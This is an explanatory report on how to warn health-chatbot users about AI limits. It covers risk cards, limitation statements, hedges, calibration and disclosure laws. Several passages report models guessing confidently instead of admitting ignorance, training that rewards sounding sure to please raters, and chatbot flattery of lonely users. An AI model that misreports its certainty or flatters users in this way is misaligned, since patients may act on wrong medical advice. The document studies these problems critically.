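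*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that researchers still dispute whether frightening people is effective, but broadly agree that telling them how to face a threat helps. It is less clear whether it matters more to tell people that an action works (response efficacy) or that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that earlier work had not properly estimated the separate effect of each.

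According to a related line of research, the mental models approach, a warning also has to fit a workable understanding of how the harm happens. For example, someone who knows that radon, a radioactive gas, seeps up from the ground can see why to test the basement.

Warning people about chatbots is harder than warning them about smoking or radon. As Zhou and colleagues observe, a warning about smoking already implies the remedy, which is to quit. "Chatbots can be unreliable" implies no particular remedy, because the same person may use one to check a drug interaction, understand a lab report or have company when lonely. Giving up chatbots would mean losing the good answers along with the bad, as happened with the blanket warning in the example of 100 answers.

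### Risk cards about chatbots

Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller explanations do more than the standard notice. They recruited 540 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. They later excluded 40 based on an attention check, leaving 500. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 people first read a set of cards, each describing a risk with a sample conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one conversation, a person asks how to prepare to start a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

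The four sets of cards differed in whether they described the risks of LLMs in general or the risks of using them for health, and in whether they opened with cards on why those risks arise. These opening cards explained, for instance, that an LLM generates text by probability and that its sources are hard to trace. The sample conversations in all four sets were about health. Readers had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information.

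Everyone then read the same five conversations, which had real answers from ChatGPT and covered pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritic knees and healthy eating. Afterwards, they rated their trust in such tools for health information, their comfort with chatbots and with ordinary web searches, and their confidence in deciding when to use an LLM.

| Measure (1 to 5) | Standard notice | Risk cards | Difference |
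|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | Significant (d = −0.45) |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 | Not significant |

The fall in trust was moderate. A random person from the notice group would report more trust than a random reader of the cards about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect. Readers of the cards thought the tools less competent and less honest, and were less willing to rely on them, share details with them or follow their advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust by a quarter of a standard deviation more than the general ones did. Explaining why the risks arise made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.07) or to confidence.

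Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would raise confidence, because people who understand a tool's risks should find it easier to decide when to use it. Confidence didn't rise, and the participants' comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. The cards described what could go wrong but gave no instructions for dealing with it. The theory of useful warnings would predict roughly this outcome, though the experiment didn't test the theory directly, because no group received such instructions.

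Some readers also drew the wrong lesson from the examples. A card about privacy led one reader to believe that an AI could "pull a real person's medical records". Others thought the sample replies were worse than anything they had seen, and one attributed this to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. When an example looks out of date, people can easily conclude that the warning doesn't apply to the chatbot they use.

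#### Who changed their minds

The researchers scored participants' knowledge of AI from two multiple-choice questions. In the group that saw only the notice, people who scored lowest trusted LLMs most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust more among low scorers than among people who scored higher, which narrowed the gap in trust. Confidence in deciding when to rely on an LLM rose only among those who already knew more about AI. That confidence fell most among people who said they don't enjoy thinking through complex problems.

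These differences are less well supported than the overall fall in trust. The researchers ran at least ten such comparisons, and only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would clearly survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The knowledge score also partly measures caution. One of its two questions was about how to treat information from an LLM, and the sensible option was to cross-check it. People who instead chose "always more trustworthy" than the internet were bound to report high trust later.

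Lower confidence isn't always a bad result. A person who knows little about LLMs but feels certain about when to use them may well be better off with some doubt. But doubt alone isn't enough for them to know which questions to take elsewhere.

#### Which uses they reconsidered

The cards moved people's preferences from chatbots towards web searches, but only for some purposes.

| Use | Shift towards web search (standard deviations) | Significant? |
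|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | 0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support | 0.25 | Borderline (p = 0.055) |
| Healthy lifestyle | 0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | No |

People preferred a chatbot to a search engine only for companionship, and they did so whichever cards they had read. This is understandable, because a list of web pages doesn't provide companionship. But the cards therefore made the least difference in a use where a chatbot's flattery, or a false impression that people oversee it, can do serious harm. A warning for lonely users probably has to offer a better alternative than a search engine, such as a helpline staffed by people.

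For medical questions, the shift towards searching looks like a success only if searching leads to better decisions. The Oxford trial gave mixed evidence on whether it does, and only for 2024 chatbots.

The experiment can't show whether the cards helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, because it measured attitudes and self-rated confidence, and participants never had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct excessive trust, but they had no independent standard for judging that 3.13 was too high or 2.73 about right. After reading a series of cards about an AI's failings, participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected of them. They read the cards once, in a paid study that took 24 minutes on average, so the effect could be much smaller on someone in a hurry to ask about a rash.

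### A skin-cancer tool that a blurred photograph can mislead

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether trust matches performance. In the study, 418 UK adults evaluated a tool that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a close-up of a mole, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the tool's training images, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

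Beforehand, everyone learned how to recognise suspicious moles, what the scores meant and how accurate the system was overall. The rest of the introduction varied.

| Group | Extra information in the introduction |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Predictions in which the tool was confident |
| Negative examples | Predictions in which it was unconfident |
| Full disclosure | One example of each |
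| Limitation | One example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the result, although the mole is the same |

The limitation group scored higher than the others on a check of whether they had taken in the demonstration, but it didn't make them more suspicious. They rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the low-information group. Their trust didn't differ significantly from that of the full-disclosure group, who had seen the same kinds of example without the distorted photographs. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the limitation itself raised trust, and certainly none that it lowered it.

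Whether the introduction had an effect depended on the measure. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. The limitation group scored higher than the low-information group on this too, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as general willingness to trust AI. The differences in case-by-case ratings remained. Ventura and colleagues conclude that a general questionnaire is less sensitive than case-by-case ratings to what people learn in an introduction.

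They then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the tool's performance, using six benchmarks, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases a participant had seen. For trust in individual predictions, the limitation and low-information groups differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks, and for estimated accuracy, on four. Because the result depends on the choice of benchmark, it is weak evidence that the limitation statement works.

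#### The cases and the introductions

Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the tool performed better on some sets than on others. On average, the set explained 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction explained only another 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the tool was doing and that this experience mattered far more than what they were told beforehand.

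That tenfold difference probably overstates what people noticed. Suppose the tool is right on 14 of 15 cases in one set and 10 of 15 in another, and everybody rates their trust in it at 70 out of 100. The first group's ratings are then about 23 points too low and the second's about 3 points too high. The set of cases would explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. The trust ratings are a fairer test because they don't depend on the benchmark. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings and the introduction a further 5.4%, so experience mattered only slightly more than the introduction.

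The researchers found no sign that calibration improved with practice either. Trust fell by about 3 points over the 15 cases, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were correct. Someone who checks moles at home is in much the same position. They may wait weeks for a specialist's verdict on a mole the app flagged, and may never get one on a mole it cleared.

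Participants also couldn't act on the limitation they had learned about. They couldn't retake the photographs, and they couldn't work out which of 15 scores was wrong just from knowing that blur can change a score. Someone using a real app could act on a warning such as "Blur and poor light can change the result. Take three photographs in daylight. If the results disagree, or if the mole has changed, show it to a doctor whatever the score." The limitation might be far more useful to people in that form, although the study doesn't show this.

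### Strengths and weaknesses, one prediction at a time

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recorded people's decisions in a non-medical task and sorted them by whether the AI was right. The 272 American participants read a table of facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. After ten practice rounds, each participant made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

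To find where the AI tended to be wrong, the researchers trained a second, simpler program on its mistakes. The program sorted people into groups of similar individuals and calculated how often the AI had been right about each group. One set of participants saw that figure beside every prediction, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", along with the AI's overall accuracy of 80%. This is more specific than an introduction because it shows how well the tool handles cases like the one the reader is looking at.

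People who worked alone got 78.0% of the decisions right. Those who saw only the AI's predictions got 79.0%, and those who were also told beforehand that it was 80% accurate got 79.6%, but neither group did significantly better than people working alone. People who were given the AI's accuracy for similar individuals got 81.5%, which was a significant improvement. Those who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction did about as well.

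The gain was small partly because the researchers deliberately made some of the figures misleading. When the AI was wrong, they set the figure suitably low about half the time and too high the other half.

| The AI's prediction | Odds of following it, compared with people who saw only the prediction |
|---|---|
| Right | 2.2 times as high |
| Wrong, with a figure below the overall 80% | 0.55 times as high |
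| Wrong, with a figure above the overall 80% | 1.9 times as high |

When the figure correctly pointed to a weakness, people followed fewer wrong predictions and trusted the right ones more, which is close to what a selective warning should do. But people given a falsely reassuring figure followed wrong predictions more often than people given no figure. The program that produced the figures distinguished the AI's mistakes from its successes only 66% of the time.

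For a health tool, this means that a list of known weaknesses can lead users to trust the tool on anything the list omits. If a symptom checker warns that it is unreliable for chest pain and headaches, a user with a swollen calf may conclude that it assesses calf problems well. A maker should therefore state which complaints it has tested, as well as those on which the tool did badly. These participants could use their own knowledge of jobs and incomes and received feedback 50 times. The man with the tight chest has neither advantage, so the result may not apply fully to medicine.

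### A limitation statement for chest pain

The statement invented earlier for that man was: "This tool can mistake a heart attack for heartburn, because it knows only what you type and cannot examine you." By the standards of risk research, it describes the threat but not the response. He learns that the answer may be wrong and that an error in his case could be dangerous, but he still has to work out what to do. He might also calm himself by deciding that such notices are there for legal reasons.

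The four judgements in the theory suggest what to add.

| What he has to judge | Wording that would help |
|---|---|
| How bad could it be? | "This tool can mistake a heart attack for heartburn." |
| Could it be wrong about me? | "It knows only what you have typed." |
| What would help? | "An ambulance crew can check your heart. This tool can't." |
| Can I do that? | "Call now. You don't have to be sure that it's your heart." |

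The last line matters because people may hesitate to call an ambulance for what could turn out to be indigestion. A button that dials the local emergency number would make calling even easier. It would also be safer than relying on the model for the number, because the model may give the wrong one, as happened in the Oxford trial. A frightened reader should probably see the instruction to call before the reasons for it.

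The reason given here also differs from those on Zhou and colleagues' cards, so their finding that reasons made no significant difference doesn't settle whether this one would. "It generates text by probability" explains an error without suggesting a remedy, whereas the man can tell from "It knows only what you have typed" that he may have left something out, such as the ache in his arm.

Zhou and colleagues recommend pairing a limitation with an immediate action, such as checking a professional source. The right action depends on the complaint. The man with the tight chest shouldn't spend time comparing websites, and telling him to give the tool more detail, which is good advice for a rash, could delay urgent care.

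Telling everyone with a tight chest to call an ambulance would send crews to many people who don't need one. In the invented test of 500 people with chest pain, the tool reassured 360, of whom 5 needed an ambulance. If all 360 obeyed the statement, crews would reach those 5 but also visit 355 people who didn't need them, or 71 for every emergency caught. The maker could narrow the instruction to people with further warning signs, such as breathlessness or pain that spreads to the arm. That would avoid many of the visits, but it would miss anyone whose heart attack feels like plain indigestion. The doctors who told Perrone that people with chest pain should skip the chatbot evidently prefer the broad version. Clinicians and emergency services should choose between the two, because the decision is about care as much as wording.

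The timing of the statement also matters. If the man read it when he installed the app last spring, he has probably forgotten it. The app could instead show the statement as soon as he mentions his chest, before offering a diagnosis. Kopka and colleagues found that most people gave up their own view once an app had contradicted it, so a warning shown below a diagnosis of heartburn may come too late.

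None of these experiments tested a limitation paired with an action. A version of Kopka and colleagues' experiment could test this fairly cheaply, using several complaints of differing urgency and a mock app that is sometimes wrong. Some participants would see only the limitation, some the limitation with the action, and some neither. The researchers would count how many right and wrong answers each group followed.

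Even a well-tested statement can't remove every obstacle to acting on it. Some people in KFF's poll had turned to AI because of the cost of seeing a provider. If the man is one of them, he may understand and believe the warning but still hesitate because of the cost of an ambulance.

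## Saying how sure the tool is of a particular answer

Everyone who mentioned their chest would see the same statement about heart attacks and heartburn, whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. An expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "70% likely", can change from one answer to the next. If it appears mostly on wrong answers, it can make people doubt those answers without making them doubt the rest.

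The tool in the earlier example gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users follow 90% of both. If it marks 25 answers as unsure, 15 of which are wrong, and users follow only 40% of the marked answers and 90% of the rest, they act on an average of 67 right answers and 10.5 wrong ones, compared with 72 and 18 without the marks. The marks prevent 7.5 errors and lose 5 good answers, whereas the blanket warning prevented 6 errors and lost 24 good answers. The benefit depends on which answers the tool marks. If it chose the 25 at random, about 20 of them would be right, and users would again lose four good answers for every error they avoided.

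### Calibration and discrimination

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 50 answers given at "90% sure", 45 should be right. If only 35 are, it is right 70% of the time and overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Researchers often summarise this as the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

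expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|).

If the same tool also gives 150 answers at "60% sure" and 90 of them are right, that group has no gap. The overall error is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0, or 5 points, even though the error is 20 points for the most confident answers, which people are most likely to act on.

Confidence scores need to be well calibrated, but they also need discrimination, which means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A tool that is right 80% of the time could put "80% sure" under every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its users would learn no more than they would from an overall accuracy figure. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if the scores are random and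 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

A model can be good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores don't match how often it is right. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten openly available models on 1,810 clinical questions. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest and least accurate, was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones but among the worst calibrated. Such a model could work well in an app that only flags doubtful answers, but it would mislead people in an app that prints a percentage.

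### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had each state its confidence. Only GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, was reasonably well calibrated. It got 82–84% right and gave confidence slightly below that.

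The researchers then removed the right answer from each list of options and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. This is worrying, but the test is a little unfair, because a model could still have enough information to determine the right answer even when it wasn't listed. "None of these" would have been a better option to add.

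Stated confidence seems to be less reliable when the question includes an image. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model tested from three open model families was overconfident about medical images, and that larger models were no better. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, though both models in that study were small. People who send a chatbot a photograph of a mole should therefore be especially wary of a confidence percentage given with the answer.

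Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Testoni and Calixto had each model answer ten times, grouped the answers that chose the same option, and calculated the entropy, a measure of how spread out they were:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If a chatbot answers "heartburn" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0. If it answers "heartburn" nine times and "heart attack" once, the entropy is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. This method performed best overall, and worked for nearly all the models, but it requires the computing power for ten answers to produce one.

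The method that takes the least computation uses probabilities that the model already calculates. An LLM builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The average probability of the chosen tokens shows how predictable the wording was. It can be high for a false statement that uses a common phrase, or low for a true statement that could be worded in many ways. Testoni and Calixto found that token probabilities were usually poor at both calibration and discrimination.

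They also tried an alternative that takes less computation, for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They counted the words and word pieces in the reasoning, the questions it contained and the number of times "Wait" appeared, then trained a simple program to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. The table gives results for the two reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B.

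| Source of the confidence score | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 and 0.74 | 16.8 and 15.9 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 0.79 and 0.77 | 1.4 and 3.9 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.84 and 0.86 | 5.1 and 6.5 |

The hesitation method had an advantage in calibration because the researchers fitted it to the models' right and wrong answers on 40% of the questions before testing it on the rest. A tool's maker could do the same if it had enough questions with known answers.

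Reliability also varied by specialty. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, with about 89% right, but it was worse calibrated than a Llama model that got about 85% right. A maker who wants to show a percentage beside answers about chest pain should therefore test that percentage on chest pain questions. The models were all tested on exam questions, which contain the relevant facts, whereas a patient at home may leave some out.

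### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The bluntest way for a tool to express uncertainty is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in several subjects. The test penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra below comes from the company's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the other three come from its October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

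| Model (autumn 2026) | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times. The one with a rate of 4% would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38 times. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The rates also apply to factual questions, and might be quite different for descriptions of symptoms.

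Still, the gap between 59% and 4% suggests that a leading model need not guess so often. Models guess partly because of how developers score and train them. On an ordinary multiple-choice exam with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, while "I don't know" never earns a point. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found another cause in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. The raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, so training a model to please them also trains it to sound sure. The models they tested are now old, but the incentive remains wherever a company rewards answers that people like.

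### "I'm not sure, but"

The most detailed early experiment on how people respond to such expressions used medical questions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, recruited 404 Americans online in September 2023. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw AI answers to them, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional search engine. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

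The study had four groups. One had no AI (114 people), and one saw the AI's answers without hedges (104). For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One of these groups (92) saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other (94) saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged.

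| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and increased accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. The impersonal hedges changed each in the same direction, but not significantly. Even the group with first-person hedges did no better than people without AI, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

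Kim and colleagues conclude that hedges in the first person work better, but their evidence for this is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement, confidence or accuracy. They did differ in how much they wanted to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones. This gives a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot a reason to prefer impersonal wording such as "It's not clear".

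An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, the share of people who followed its answer is the same as the share who got the question wrong.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
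| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure", cut agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 points and with right answers by only 3.0, even though hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong. People could look things up, so a hedge may have prompted them to check, much as the reminder did for logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. People who saw first-person hedges also followed fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, 56.4% compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw one. That comparison is only suggestive, but occasional hedges seem to have made people warier of the system in general.

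Random hedges looked helpful in the experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 randomly hedged answers would include 900 right and 100 wrong. If the first-person hedges had the same effects as in the experiment, people would lose 27 right answers and avoid about 8 wrong ones. With the impersonal wording, they would lose about 105 right answers and avoid 15 wrong ones. Placing hedges on the wrong answers therefore matters more when the tool is more accurate.

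The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw the impersonal wording more often thought that the question was hard or the sources disagreed. A patient who reads "I'm not sure whether these two medicines are safe together" may ring a pharmacist, who probably knows, while one who reads "It's not clear whether they are safe together" may conclude that nobody knows.

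### More detail, less checking

That experiment's software is long out of date, and today's systems can show uncertainty in much more detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates the same kind of medical questions, again with four right AI answers and four wrong ones. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing the whole answer's uncertainty. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

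The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without any uncertainty display. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Perhaps the mostly unshaded text looked as if someone had checked it, although the experiment can't confirm that.

The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked the AI's answers less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant wrote, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information." The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the paper also reports that the diagram group clicked on links for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which cannot average 32%.

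Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. This has some support, since people who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while the group shown no uncertainty had no significant difference. More selective checking should have improved accuracy, but none of the displays changed it significantly, and it was about 65% with the diagram and 66% with no display. The scores came from an older model's own estimates, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence in, so people who relied on the diagram instead of searching had replaced an independent check with the system's own estimates.

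An experiment that measured only agreement would not detect this result. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with AI errors and found that nearly every study measured reliance, while few measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything. In health, checking is useful in itself, because someone who rings a pharmacist about one answer may also mention a symptom that the chatbot never asked about.

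### What people think "85% confident" means

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight American chatbot users a conversation about a medicine's side effects with various confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

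A person who takes a confidence score of "85%" to mean that the answer has already been checked will check it less than someone who takes it to mean that the tool is wrong about one time in seven. Replacing the number with words such as "very confident" doesn't solve the problem, because people also differ widely in what they mean by them. A maker could instead print what the score is based on: "In testing, 85 of every 100 answers with this label were right." This is much less open to interpretation, and the maker has to test the tool before printing it.

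The same team ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots included an indication of confidence. People who saw a high one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and people who saw a low one rated it at 3.62. The low indications included "30%", so people evidently did not take them literally. They rated the medical answers slightly lower than the others, whatever the indication.

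Participants in that experiment made no decisions and each saw only one answer, so it can't show what people do once they have learned how a chatbot expresses confidence. An answer's ordinary wording may matter more than any confidence label. In a small experiment about obscure capital cities, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm certain it's..." nearly 90% of the time, and on answers beginning "It's..." just as often. When the answer began with a phrase of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. If the same holds for health questions, people will rely on an answer that leaves out the chatbot's uncertainty as much as on one that claims to be certain.

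### Hedging everything, and being confidently wrong

A maker could avoid blame for sounding too sure by hedging every answer, but the hedge would then be no more than a disclaimer, and people would presumably learn to skip it. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that the AI hedged to avoid responsibility. Denecke and Gabarron varied how tentative the tone was, but a tentative tone has the same weakness unless it changes with the reliability of the answer.

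A maker could easily show whether its tool's hedges mean anything by publishing the error rates for marked and unmarked answers. In the invented example of 100 answers, 15 of the 25 marked answers were wrong, compared with 5 of the 75 unmarked ones. If the two rates were similar, the maker should drop the hedges.

Some errors are harder to catch because the tool makes them with high confidence. If the man with the tight chest doesn't mention the ache in his arm, the chatbot could answer his message ten times and say "heartburn" every time, because all ten answers start from the same incomplete description. Comparing answers can reveal that a model alternates between two possibilities, but not that the description leaves out a symptom. The chatbot's confidence might even be well calibrated for people whose only symptoms are the ones he described.

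The tool should ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned before giving a confidence score, or state what its confidence depends on, as in "Heartburn is likely only if the pain hasn't spread and you aren't short of breath." Unlike a number, that wording gives the patient a way to discover an error himself.

Confident errors also lead people to make worse use of later answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had some participants play 50 rounds of the capital cities game with feedback after each. People who received five confidently wrong answers in the first 20 rounds scored worse than those with a reliable partner. They still scored worse in the last 30 rounds, although the expressions of confidence were reliable by then. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when people learned that a confident answer was wrong, and suggest erring on the side of caution because people mind following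 bad advice more than missing good advice.

Even a well-placed hedge leaves people to work out what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains why a passage is doubtful and suggests how to respond. Eighteen people checked long texts more efficiently with it than with simple confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The study was small and not about medicine, but it suggests that a hedge, like a limitation statement, should come with an action: "I'm not sure about this dose. Check the leaflet or ring a pharmacist before you take it."

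### When the advice must be firm and the diagnosis isn't

In an emergency, being cautious about claiming a diagnosis can be the wrong policy. Suppose the man does mention the ache in his arm, and adds that he is short of breath. The model estimates a 30% chance of a heart attack and a 70% chance of something less serious. "This is probably not a heart attack" would accurately express the model's uncertainty, but he could die if it persuaded him not to get help.

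The chatbot has two things to be sure or unsure about, what is wrong with him and what he should do. If *p* is the chance of a heart attack, *B* the benefit of an ambulance when he is having one, and *C* the cost of an ambulance when he isn't, he should call if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If the benefit of calling when it is his heart is 49 times the harm of calling when it isn't, he should call whenever the chance that it's his heart is above 2%. The 49 is invented, and clinicians and emergency services would have to choose the real ratio. But 30% is far above the threshold for any plausible ratio, so the advice to call can be almost certain while the diagnosis remains quite uncertain. With the invented ratio, he should call even if the model put the chance that it wasn't his heart at 95%.

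The tool should therefore hedge the diagnosis but not the instruction. "I'm not sure, but you may want to consider calling an ambulance" is a bad message because it hedges the instruction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No", and some people then rejected correct answers. Nobody seems to have tested this with emergency advice, but a better message would probably make the uncertainty a reason to call: "Call an ambulance now. I can't tell whether this is your heart, and you need someone who can check."

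This wording is also honest, and a false alarm shouldn't make the patient distrust the chatbot. If it tells a man "You are having a heart attack" and the crew finds heartburn, he knows it was confidently wrong and may ignore it next time. If it had told him that he needed checking, it would not have been wrong. Warren and colleagues' advice to be cautious still applies to the claim about his heart, but not to the instruction, because here missing good advice is much worse than following bad advice.

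Most calibration tests would not show whether the model is accurate enough for the 2% threshold. If it puts the chance of a heart attack at 1% when the true figure is 5%, it is off by only 4 percentage points, which would look excellent in a table of calibration errors. But 1% is below the threshold and 5% is above it, so the man would get the wrong advice. A maker who wants to use such estimates in emergencies has to test them at the low end of the scale, on enough people to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

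## What the law requires tools to say, and what the fine print does

Legislators have mostly regulated the statements that are easiest to write. American and European rules require many tools to disclose that they are machines, and some prohibit tools from posing as doctors. Detailed requirements to describe performance and limits apply mainly to medical devices, and a maker can sometimes keep its product out of that category through careful wording. The man with the tight chest may therefore be told that his chatbot is an AI, which he already knows, but not that it can mistake a heart attack for heartburn.

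### Duties to identify the machine

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with instructions for reaching a person. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and is spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

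The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone check the advice, and a real check probably protects patients better than a label. But the statute doesn't define how careful the review must be, so a doctor who skims the draft and signs it might satisfy the law. The law also doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot at home, because no clinic is involved.

Utah's HB 452 (2025) regulates mental health chatbots. It covers generative AI products that converse much as a therapist would, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe they can. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and not a human before the first use, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers can gain a defence against some claims of unlicensed practice by filing a safety policy with the state and following it. This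 optional policy must cover how the supplier ensures that users understand the chatbot's purpose, capabilities and limitations, which is much more demanding than the compulsory notice.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to nearly any AI system that interacts with people, whatever the subject. Since August 2026, providers have had to design these systems so that people know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception probably covers someone who opens a chatbot on purpose, so that person may not be owed even this notice.

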